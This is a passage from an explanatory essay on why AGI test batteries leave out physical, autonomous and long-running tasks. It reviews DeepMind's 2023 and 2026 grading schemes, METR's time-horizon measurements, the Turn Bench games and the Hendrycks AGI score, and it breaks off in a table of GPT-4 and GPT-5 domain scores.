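# Why AGI Tests Leave Out Physical and Long-Running Tasks, and What That Does to Claims That AGI Has Arrived

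## What an AGI task battery is, and three kinds of task it leaves out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. Researchers disagree about which tasks count, and Fortune (2026) reported that some computer scientists avoid the term because they consider it undefined and unmeasurable. To decide whether a system qualifies, those who use the term usually propose giving it a large collection of tests and comparing its results with people's. Nearly all such collections consist of cognitive tasks, which a person does by thinking, reading, speaking or using a computer, without having to move or handle objects.

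That leaves out a good part of what people do all day, including work with the hands and, in practice, running something without supervision and completing a project that lasts weeks. The gap has become a public matter because prominent people now say that AGI is here. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both said so in September 2026, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had named a definition or a test.

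### From a score to a claim about intelligence

A task battery is a fixed collection of tests whose combined results people read as a measure of a broad ability. The prototype is the intelligence test, in which a test-taker completes number sequences and word puzzles and a psychologist adds up the marks. The total stands for general cognitive ability, which no single puzzle measures. Psychologists call the quality a score is meant to measure the construct. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue that AI benchmarks, the field's standard tests, are the same sort of measuring instrument, and set out what must be true before a benchmark score supports any wider conclusion.

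The raw result is an average. If a battery has n items, and ℓ records how far the system's answer f(xᵢ) to item i falls from the correct answer yᵢ, the measured error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The tester wants to know R(f), the error to expect on new items of the same kind. The average error on the test items is a sound estimate of R(f) if the system has not seen the items before, if they are independent random draws from one population, and if there are enough of them. Suppose a system answers 90% of 200 questions correctly. Under those conditions, its success rate on all such questions is probably within about four points of 90%.

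Any inference beyond that needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A. One such inference goes from the test's items to other problems, and another goes from the items to the construct the test is meant to measure. For AGI, both go far beyond the test items. The relevant population would be everything people can do, and nobody has a list of those tasks to sample from at random. If a kind of task had no chance of being selected, the score gives no direct information about it, and adding more items of the existing kinds doesn't change that.

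Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people's scores on different cognitive tests tend to rise and fall together, so a few tests are enough to predict a fair amount about the rest. Tests for people can also leave out basic physical skills. A law exam need not check whether candidates can clear a table, since nearly all of them can. Neither pattern is guaranteed to hold for an AI system, and the people who build benchmarks often do not check. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of which came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure.

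A level scheme defines AGI as a series of grades, each tied to performance on a range of tasks. The best known comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reserves the grade "Competent AGI" for a system at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. The paper doesn't include a battery, but it explains how to interpret the results of one. A system that passes most of a future battery, including new tasks that testers keep adding, can be treated as general for practical purposes, because whatever it still fails will be too specialised to matter. A few tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot are enough to deny it the label. The verdict therefore depends heavily on which tasks testers may include.

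### Table, shop and ledger

A physical task requires sensing and moving things in the material world, through a body or a robot. Clearing the table in an unfamiliar house is an example. The person or robot has to tell a finished glass from one that somebody means to come back to, carry wet china without dropping it, find the bin, and decide whether the cheese goes in the fridge. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a similar task, working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, as one of five tests for AGI. It was the only one that called for a robot. The others included understanding a film and writing a long program without bugs.

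Real-world autonomy means taking ongoing responsibility in an open setting, with other people and real consequences, without step-by-step supervision. Running a small shop requires it. A supplier delivers late, a regular customer wants a refund that the shop's policy forbids, the rent goes up, and the shopkeeper has to work out which of these matters most this week. The work need not be physical, since the owner of an online shop may never touch the stock. The job is hard because it has no end point and mistakes cost money.

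A long-horizon task is one that would take a skilled person days, weeks or longer, such as replacing a company's accounting system. Somebody has to find out how the old system works, including its unwritten rules, then move years of records, run both systems side by side through a month-end and trace the discrepancies. The project requires neither a body nor much autonomy, because all the work happens on a computer and a manager may check every stage. It is difficult because it is long, and a poor choice of ledger codes in the first week may not cause problems until the fifth.

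Real jobs mix these demands, and so do some proposed tests. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman suggested giving an AI system $100,000 and asking it to turn it into $1 million over several months. This would test autonomy and endurance together without requiring a body.

### By rule, by format, by cost

Physical tasks are left out mostly by written rule. One of the six principles that Morris and colleagues set for any definition of AGI includes cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones (tests of control over one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help) but does not require physical ones. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, defines AGI as AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", which excludes nursing, roofing and table-clearing. But the definition expressly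 includes long tasks, in the form of "complex, months-long projects".

METR's definition of AGI includes projects that take several weeks, and the DeepMind principles do not exclude them. They are left out later, when someone builds the test. A standard benchmark needs a set of items with correct answers, a formula for scoring them and a ranking of the results. Short digital tasks with checkable answers fit this format better than a week of running a shop, which has no answer key. Morris and colleagues expected complex, open-ended tasks to be hard to turn into benchmarks, but also to have better ecological validity, which is how closely a test matches the real activity it is supposed to represent.

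A test's format affects its results, as does the choice of tasks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and in some cases found closer agreement between tests that shared a score format or task structure than between tests that supposedly measured the same ability. Tasks that are easy to score also tend to be easy to train on. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the solutions. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. A battery of checkable tasks therefore tests AI systems in the areas where they improve fastest. METR has begun to test other kinds of task.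 Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires judgement, and considered none of the results useful.

Many tasks that the format allows are left out because they cost too much to include. METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated rate, usually half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the measurements for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. To place a task on this scale, testers need to know how long people take to do it, and the direct way to find out is to pay people to do it. This is cheap for a twenty-minute task. But if the accounts renovation took six weeks of forty hours, having five people attempt it at $100 an hour would take 1,200 hours and cost $120,000. A battery of 228 such tasks would cost more than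 $27 million before any AI system was tested.

Testers can save money by estimating how long tasks take people, and METR's latest update includes some tasks with estimated durations. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities it tracks are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Testers also have the expense of keeping test items private and replacing any that leak, because a system that saw the items in training can score well without having the ability being tested.

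Format and cost are also the main reasons task batteries leave out real-world autonomy, since a proper test needs real customers, real money and someone accountable for the losses. A written rule plays some part too. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should require a system to demonstrate the necessary abilities but not to be deployed in the open world, because deployment brings in legal, social and ethical obstacles that have little to do with what the system can do.

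The difference between these routes matters to anyone reading a claim about AGI. A reader can see a written rule and dispute it, but can't tell from a definition that every item in the eventual battery took less than a day and came with an answer key.

### Mind, work or economy

People who ask "is this AGI?" may want to know whether the system matches a human mind, can do human work, or will transform the economy. Each question has its own definitions of AGI.

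*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes testing AI systems and a broad sample of adults on the same tasks to see where each system falls in the human range. The tasks would cover ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. The paper says a machine with all the cognitive capabilities of people would be "a philosophical milestone". OpenAI, in its 2018 charter, uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which, read literally, includes many jobs that require physical work. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant it literally, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. Economic definitions require results such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10%. The related term "transformative AI" refers to social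 change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

For the same system, the answer to one question could be yes and the answer to another no. Morris and colleagues note that a system may be technically able to do valuable work that it never does, for legal or social reasons. Burnell and colleagues say their cognitive tests do not replace trials in the actual workflow, and they expect those trials to help predict economic effects. In ordinary talk, people mix these questions together and add others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that many people now say AGI when they mean superhuman intelligence or are wondering whether the machine is conscious.

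### How AGI came to mean cognitive tasks

The history of the term AGI shows that the restriction to cognitive tasks was a choice. The first known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where Gubrud (1997) argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each set off an uncontrollable arms race. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems, conscious or not, that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would normally call for a human mind. His examples were organising and running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle.

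Gubrud worried about a production and war machine that could run itself, so he asked for a machine that could run a mine day after day, among real hazards. A system confined to written questions would not have worried him. He did not ask for a machine with hands, since he wrote of replacing human brains, and his machine would presumably work through the equipment of the mine or the aircraft.

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as the title of a book, which appeared in 2007. The book's definition required some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. Unlike Gubrud's paper, the definition did not mention mines or battles. Legg and Goertzel made the term popular among computer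 scientists, and Morris and colleagues summarise their usage as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

Legg's own wording in 2023 was "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks", by which he meant the tasks that people ordinarily manage. Marcus objected in his newsletter that this lowered the bar, and his first counterexample was coping with unusual circumstances while driving. It is unclear whether driving counts as a cognitive task, because a driver mostly sits still and makes judgements, as Gubrud's pilot does, but those judgements control a car moving through a street. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* still lists whether AGI needs a body among the actively disputed points in defining the term.

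Legg has since divided his standard in two. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he described "minimal AGI" as an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" as one that covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Both definitions cover only cognitive tasks, so a physical task such as clearing a table counts towards neither.

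## Google DeepMind's level schemes of 2023 and 2026

Legg helped write two Google DeepMind papers that propose ways to grade AI systems against a cognitive standard for AGI. The 2023 paper ranks systems on a grid and explains why it doesn't require physical tasks. The 2026 paper replaces the grid's open-ended range of tasks with ten mental faculties and a procedure for comparing AI systems with people on them. Neither paper contains a finished test.

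### The 2023 grid

Morris and colleagues started from nine existing definitions of AGI or similar concepts, from Alan Turing's imitation game to a 2023 essay that declared existing chatbots to be AGI. They drew six principles from these. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works internally. It should consider both generality and performance. It should cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks and treat physical ones as optional. It should count what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it. Testers should choose tasks with ecological validity. Finally, the definition should set out stages, like the car industry's levels of driving automation, instead of a single endpoint.

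The stages combine two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. On the generality scale, a system is either narrow, handling a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", or general, handling a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including metacognitive ones.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
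|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs for pay |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
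| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None yet |

The percentiles compare a system with people who already have the skill in question. A test of English writing, for example, would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system earns a general grade by reaching the stated performance on most cognitive tasks, so it can still do worse on some. In September 2023 the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did most other tasks, including mathematics, at the Emerging level, so Morris and colleagues graded them Emerging AGI overall. Models are no longer weak at mathematics. The AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems.

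A household robot that could cook, clean, mend and carry in any home but could not write a letter would fit neither the narrow nor the general column. Its tasks are too many and too open-ended for the first, and because they are physical they do not count towards the second. Morris and colleagues write that physical ability "increases a system's generality", but their grid has nowhere to record the increase, so a language model that learned to control that robot would keep the same rating.

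### The case for an optional body

"Levels of AGI" (2023) argues in one paragraph for leaving out physical tasks. It says that most definitions of AGI focus on cognitive tasks, that AI systems' physical abilities lag behind their other abilities despite progress in robotics, and that physical skill widens what a system can do but isn't a precondition of AGI.

The claim that most definitions focus on cognitive tasks doesn't fit well with the nine in the paper. Only Legg and Goertzel's is explicitly limited to such tasks. Turing's game is a conversation, and the essay about chatbots is based on what chatbots do, so those two also lean toward cognitive tasks. But Gubrud wanted machines that could run a factory. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, asked for a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human, and he didn't exclude any kind of task. Suleyman wanted complex tasks in the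 open world, OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, and Marcus's list includes a kitchen task.

Even if a clear majority of researchers left out physical work, that would be a good reason to leave it out for only some of the paper's purposes. One stated aim is a shared vocabulary, and a definition far from ordinary usage would confuse people. But the paper is also meant to help people assess risks and think about social consequences, and for those purposes it matters how much of the world's work is physical, however many researchers leave it out.

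The remark that robots lag was true in 2023, and it explains why leaving out physical tasks was convenient. Including them would have left the general column nearly empty and useless for telling one language model from another. That doesn't make the rule right, because a measure of generality ought to reflect such a lag. Leaving out physical tasks also makes the grade less informative to anyone who needs a system to do physical work. Morris and colleagues kept a language model that wrote good essays but got its facts wrong at the lower grade until its weaker skills improved, yet they don't mark down a system that reasons well but cannot handle objects. If robots catch up, the lag will no longer support the rule, though the meaning of general intelligence will not have changed.

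A better defence follows from the principle about marking stages. A machine that did all non-physical work as well as skilled people would matter enormously, and a definition that also required physical skills, such as plastering a ceiling, would give warning too late. This is a strong argument for naming that stage but a weaker one for calling it "AGI" without qualification, since a third column for physical tasks would have marked the same stage and kept the difference visible. Morris and her co-authors did something similar for autonomy, which has its own table.

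It is coherent to say that physical skill adds generality without being a prerequisite for AGI. Any threshold short of the maximum leaves something optional, and people who cannot move are plainly intelligent, a point often made in the debate about whether minds need bodies. But the scheme still needs a reason to allow this omission and not others. Morris and colleagues require metacognition because a system will meet uses that nobody could prepare it for, and it has to be able to learn them. This argument supports requiring the ability to learn, but it gives no reason to count learning to use a new spreadsheet and ignore learning to use a new tin-opener.

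"Levels of AGI" allows that experience in a body may turn out to be necessary for the world knowledge that some cognitive tasks require, or may at least be one way of getting it, and that embodiment then "may be critical to some paths toward AGI". Physical tasks would still stay out of the definition, because a body would matter only as a means of succeeding at cognitive tasks. Suppose that judging reliably when a loaded tray is about to tip requires having carried one. A system without a body would then fail questions about trays, and the failure would count as a cognitive one. The concession is therefore compatible with leaving physical tasks out, provided the test battery includes such questions. Someone who draws the questions from school exams and office work may not think of them.

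### Potential, realism and autonomy

The paper uses labour to illustrate its principle of potential over deployment. If AGI meant having replaced a certain share of workers, nobody could identify one until employers had made the replacements. Defining it as the ability to replace them makes laws and public opinion irrelevant. This seems right up to a point, since a system that drafts contracts as well as a lawyer can do so before any bar association allows it to.

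It is less clear what counts as showing potential. A system shows that it can answer a written question by answering it, and only driving would convince anyone that it can drive. The closest it could come to showing that it can run a shop for a year is to run one for a year, perhaps with supervised accounts and a cap on losses. Under the principle, a system does not need a licence or a willing employer, but a reader could easily conclude that it does not need the trial either.

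Morris and colleagues estimated that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, was at the Expert level in the narrow column because it made pictures better than most people can draw. They add that it may have been only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that got the best out of it. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate "deployed rather than idealized performance". It is hard to follow this advice and also disregard deployment when the question is whether a system can cope with customers, interruptions and the passing of time.

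The principle of ecological validity also fits poorly with the exclusion of physical tasks. Under this principle, testers should choose tasks that people value, whether financially, socially or artistically, and should avoid choosing measures merely because a computer can score them. Caring for a sick parent or mending a roof meets this standard better than nearly anything in a written exam, but the cognitive rule excludes both. A tester can follow both principles by choosing realistic non-physical tasks, but this leaves out some of the tasks people value most. Physical activity also recurs in the paper's examples. Its discussion of whether the people in a comparison should be allowed tools uses the example of a driver with modern safety equipment.

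A car that could drive itself anywhere without human help would probably be a Level 4 or 5 narrow AI on the grid, in the same column as a chess program, because driving is one task. Yet that one task includes dealing with fog, roadworks, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and a child's ball rolling out between parked cars. The car's effect on professional drivers' livelihoods would not count toward a rating in the general column.

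Yet the paper attaches its predictions about society to the general column. The table's caption says that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved". This could easily be true, since much work is done at desks, but the paper gives no argument for it. The discussion of risk goes further and associates Expert AGI with job losses, because machines would become good enough to replace workers in one industry after another. An Expert grade would be evidence about an industry's non-physical tasks, so a building firm could replace its estimators and payroll clerk on that evidence and still need all its bricklayers.

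A separate table sets out six levels of autonomy. At the lowest, people do everything. Above that, the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work, and finally a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues estimate which grade of AI is likely to make each level possible. They match the collaborator with Competent AGI, and the agent with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. Their example of an agent is a personal assistant, and they note that nobody had yet reached that level. So a manager who takes "AGI" to mean a new employee who needs no supervision is picturing something two grades above Competent on this scheme.

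The paper separates autonomy from AGI because people choose how much autonomy to allow. They may build an AGI and never let it act alone, just as a driving examiner may want a car with no automation even when more automated ones exist. This is a good reason to leave permission out of a definition of AGI, but working unsupervised is also an ability. The paper describes a full agent partly as one that acts as intended without continuous oversight and knows when to consult someone. Knowing when to ask for help is already among the metacognitive tasks the paper proposes for an AGI benchmark. Working sensibly for a month with nobody to ask is not, although a tester could check for it too.

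### Naming one task that the system cannot do

Morris and colleagues let a tester disqualify a system by naming a few ordinary human tasks that it cannot do, so nobody has to list every human ability. Whether a system passes then depends almost entirely on whether the tester may name physical tasks.

If physical tasks counted, a language model without a robot would not be a Competent AGI, because it cannot clear the table in an unfamiliar house and nearly any adult can. It would not be an Emerging AGI either, because that grade compares it with an unskilled person, who can also clear a table. The 2023 grading of ChatGPT would therefore be wrong, as would any general grade for a system without a body, however well it did everything else. This is a drawback of counting physical tasks. Neither the ChatGPT of 2023 nor a bodiless system that outperformed every scientist alive would receive a general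 grade, and people who track progress need to tell them apart.

If physical tasks are inadmissible, the tester has to find a non-physical task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The cognitive rule still allows long tasks, such as organising a wedding over four months, which ordinary couples manage with emails, phone calls, lists and money. A system that loses track in the ninth week and books two caterers is not AGI under a literal reading of the paper. But the tester can find this out only by having the system organise a wedding, or do something very similar, and waiting four months.

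Skilled projects are harder to classify. The grid compares a system with skilled adults, but a system is disqualified only for failing tasks that people can typically do. Most people lack the skill to replace a company's accounting system, so failing at that might lower a system's score slightly without disqualifying it.

How many lost marks a system can afford is also open. The paper declines to set a pass mark and suggests only that it would be very high and probably below 100%. It mentions 90% as an example of the kind of rule it hesitates to adopt. Take that figure for illustration. Let a system succeed at 95% of the non-physical tasks in a battery and at none of the physical ones, and let p be the share of tasks that are physical. Its overall score is

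0.95 × (1 − p),

which reaches 0.90 only if p is no more than about 0.053, or one task in nineteen. With one physical task in every twenty the system passes, and with one in every fifteen it fails. Nobody has a principled way to decide between those two mixtures.

The justification for tolerating some failures was that they would be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice. That may be true of the last few obscure puzzles in a cognitive battery, but not of failing to clear a table, which is an ordinary task.

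### Ten faculties and a percentile for each

The 2026 paper shares three authors with the 2023 one, Legg among them, but takes a different approach. Instead of asking how many tasks a system can do, Burnell and colleagues ask whether it has the mental abilities that let people do tasks in general. Eight of their faculties are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing outputs such as text, speech and movement
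- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching between tasks

The last two of the ten, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. Google DeepMind presents the list as a hypothesis and a starting point.

A single weakness counts for more in the 2026 scheme than it did in 2023. The 2023 grid required a given standard on most tasks, but under the 2026 scheme a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties does not match the generality of human intelligence. DeepMind's own definition of AGI is similarly demanding. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report on an interview Legg gave to the Financial Times, summarises it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain.

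Testing would have three steps. The testers first give the system a broad suite of tasks covering every faculty. Each task should target a specific ability, the items should be private so that they don't appear in any system's training data, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. Tasks should also vary in format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the ability. The testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed on each faculty. If 2,000 people took the attention tasks and the system beat 1,300 of them, it would be at the 65th percentile for attention. The ten percentiles make up the system's cognitive profile.

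Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. A system below the human median on any faculty is likely to struggle in at least some real settings. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anybody in the sample, though the researchers would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They do not name a profile at which a system becomes AGI.

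The 2026 scheme is easier in one respect, because it compares systems with adults in general, while the 2023 scheme compared them with adults who already had the skill. This makes little difference for keeping one's attention on a dull task, but a great deal for drafting a contract or reading a scan, which the median adult cannot do. A profile above the median throughout would be good evidence that a system thinks as well as most people, but much weaker evidence that it could take over most people's jobs, because it would be competing with the people who do those jobs now.

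### Where the body went

Burnell and colleagues do not repeat the 2023 rule about physical tasks, but their appendix, which lists the specific abilities within each faculty, gives motor control only one line and a reference. The line, under generation, reads "The ability to control a body or robotic actuators". Visual perception has thirteen abilities, from detecting contrast to understanding what one reads, and speech has five.

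The appendix is meant to list what one would expect of a generally intelligent system. Read literally, it requires an AGI to control a body, which the 2023 paper explicitly did not require. The 2026 paper does not comment on this. A footnote says that systems need not have every sense, but no footnote makes a similar exception for movement.

Scoring could hide a system's lack of physical ability. The simplest method the paper mentions is to combine the results of all the tasks within a faculty. The generation faculty covers text, audio, action and thought, though thoughts may be impossible to evaluate. Suppose, for illustration, that a tester weights the other three equally, and likewise the three abilities under action. Motor control then counts for one ninth of the generation score. If the median person averages 80%, a system with no body scores zero on motor control and needs to average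 90% on the rest to match that. A system that writes, speaks and operates a computer well could exceed 90%, and its profile would show better-than-median generation although it could not pick up a cup. The paper leaves the method open and suggests that a more sophisticated statistical model might do better than simple averaging.

The paper covers touch, smell and temperature in one short paragraph. It says that all three could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing, but does not develop them because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear. It does include knowledge of the physical world. Intuitive physics appears under both memory and problem solving, and covers gravity, momentum, force and the fact that objects continue to exist when out of sight. A system can show that it understands these by predicting what will happen to a plate as it slides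 off a table, even if it could not catch the plate.

Speed is also outside the ten faculties, though a system needs it for almost any physical task. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to recognise a hazard in time. They want testers to measure response speed across all the faculties, but they don't treat it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also leave out a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do, such as how readily it takes risks. A shop owner deciding whether to leave an AI system in charge for a fortnight would want to know about these before almost anything else.

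### Planning as a stand-in for long projects

The paper addresses long projects under planning, one of the executive functions. It says that a system unable to plan "would likely struggle with long-horizon, multi-step tasks", and adds that researchers still need to demonstrate such links between faculties and practical performance. It is sensible to expect a system that plans poorly to fail at a six-week accounting project, but good planning in a short test is only weak evidence that it would succeed. The project also requires remembering in the fifth week why certain ledger codes were chosen in the first, noticing that a total has drifted, and running a check at the end of the month without a reminder.

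The taxonomy includes all of these abilities, under the names episodic memory, error monitoring and prospective memory. The protocol measures each with its own tasks, to isolate abilities and diagnose weaknesses. Separate measurements cannot show whether the abilities work together for six weeks. The paper recognises the general point and treats cognitive tests and trials in the actual workflow as complementary. Cognitive tests help to explain why a system fails, and trials inform the decision to deploy it. This division is reasonable as long as nobody uses a cognitive profile to judge whether a system can do a job.

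### Tests built so far

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind announced a public contest to create the missing tests, with $200,000 in prizes, on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. It covered the five faculties for which they thought good tests were scarcest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. It left perception and generation, the two faculties that include touch and motor control, to existing benchmarks. Those benchmarks are plentiful for images and text, but the contest did nothing to fill the taxonomy's own gaps in physical abilities.

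One winning entry, Turn Bench, turns planning and endurance into simple turn-based games. The blogger zxsimon describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. It won a prize for executive functions. In one set of games, the player gathers resources or spends several turns building a farm to produce them, and the goal changes midway. In the other, the player commands three creatures against three opponents and has to discover which creature beats which. Five human testers found the creature battles trivial, while some leading models did badly. In one farm game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five game days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building.

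These informative failures concern sticking to a plan and knowing when to drop it. But a game lasts only about twenty turns, and even that was expensive, because a run covers eight variants with a hundred scenarios each and models write paragraphs of reasoning before every move. So zxsimon cut the games short. In the farm games, a model wins as soon as it switches to the right strategy, because models that switch correctly almost always go on to win. In the battles, the program simulates the ending once either side has a single creature left. Both shortcuts make sense, but they remove the part of the task in which a player has to keep going. Five testers are also far fewer than the large representative sample in DeepMind's protocol. The author writes that a good evaluation should either closely match its eventual use or give stable results across varied conditions, and that Turn Bench does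 neither.

The 2026 paper profiles only three systems, all hypothetical. DeepMind has since published a different kind of benchmark. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes it as 544 simple everyday prompts that check whether a model answers correctly every time. Reliability is a large part of what an unsupervised worker needs, but a model can answer all the prompts reliably without remembering any earlier one.

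Independent work raises doubt about the faculties themselves. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 openly available language models text versions of 13 classic psychological tasks and compared the results with data from the original human studies. One was the n-back task, in which a person watches a sequence of items and says whether the current one matches the item a set number of steps earlier. Like people, the models wrongly reported a match more often for lures than for control items, but they made this error on control items much more often than people did. Groups of tasks that are supposed to share a cognitive ability predicted model performance no better than random groups of the same size.

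If that holds more widely, a model's score for "attention" may be a poor predictor of how it will do on an untested attention task. The study used only open-weight models and text tasks, and its groupings were not DeepMind's ten, so the result is a reason for caution about the scheme but doesn't refute it. It does bear directly on forecasting, because anyone who uses a cognitive scheme to predict what a system can do has to infer its performance on untested work from its scores on tested faculties.

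Other researchers are already using faculty profiles for that purpose. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, measured six AI systems on 18 cognitive capabilities and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how much each capability mattered in their work. They combined the two to score how well an AI system suits a given duty. They considered an older scheme for describing jobs that gives a prominent place to physical strength and coordination, but left those categories out because they "do not apply to AI". This procedure would therefore score only the cognitive side of a physiotherapist's duties. Prunty and colleagues advise employers to treat the scores as a shortlist and to run a pilot before handing over any work.

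## An AGI score built on human intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) came out some months before DeepMind published its ten faculties. It proposes a different ten, taken from the theory behind most modern IQ tests, and scores two real systems on them. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. His 32 co-authors include Gary Marcus, who once proposed a robot cook as a test for AGI, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped establish that theory. The paper's scale runs from 0 to 100%, where 100% means AGI, and a system can score 100% without doing any physical tasks.

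### The map behind IQ tests

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory sorts human cognitive abilities into three layers. The bottom layer holds dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling a list of words or mentally rotating a shape. The middle layer holds broad abilities, such as visual processing and fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). In some versions, the top layer is a general factor that psychologists call g, which represents the tendency Spearman noticed for people who do well on one test to do well on others.

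Psychologists identified these layers by factor analysis. They gave many different tests to large numbers of people and looked for clusters of tests on which the same people did well. Suppose people who can repeat a phone number backwards also tend to be good at following long spoken instructions, but are only slightly better than others at spotting a wrong note. A psychologist would then group the first two tasks under one ability and put the third under another. The method detects only abilities on which people differ, so it would miss table-clearing if everybody did it equally well, however much skill it took.

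The theory's name suggests more agreement than there was. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, compares the theory to an arranged marriage. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had developed one model of broad abilities, and John Carroll published a similar one in 1993 after a very large survey of earlier studies. In 1999 the test designer Richard Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a joint label, because the teams revising two IQ tests needed a common vocabulary. Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction, while Carroll thought it probably reflected something in the brain but admitted it might be a mathematical artefact. Neither was happy with how the label caught on, but the combined theory became the basis of most major intelligence tests that a psychologist gives to one person at a time.

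Critics have called the evidence for the theory circular because test designers built their tests to fit it and then used the results to confirm it. McGrew considers the objection out of date. He cites an analysis of six test batteries and more than 3,900 people that supported the theory's classification of 65 of 66 tests. That is good evidence about people, but it doesn't show that the same clusters exist in AI systems, and the CogBattery results give some reason to doubt that they do.

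### Ten domains at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains worth ten points each.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
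| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retell a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
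| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech in a noisy room | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say which of two numbers is larger, quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

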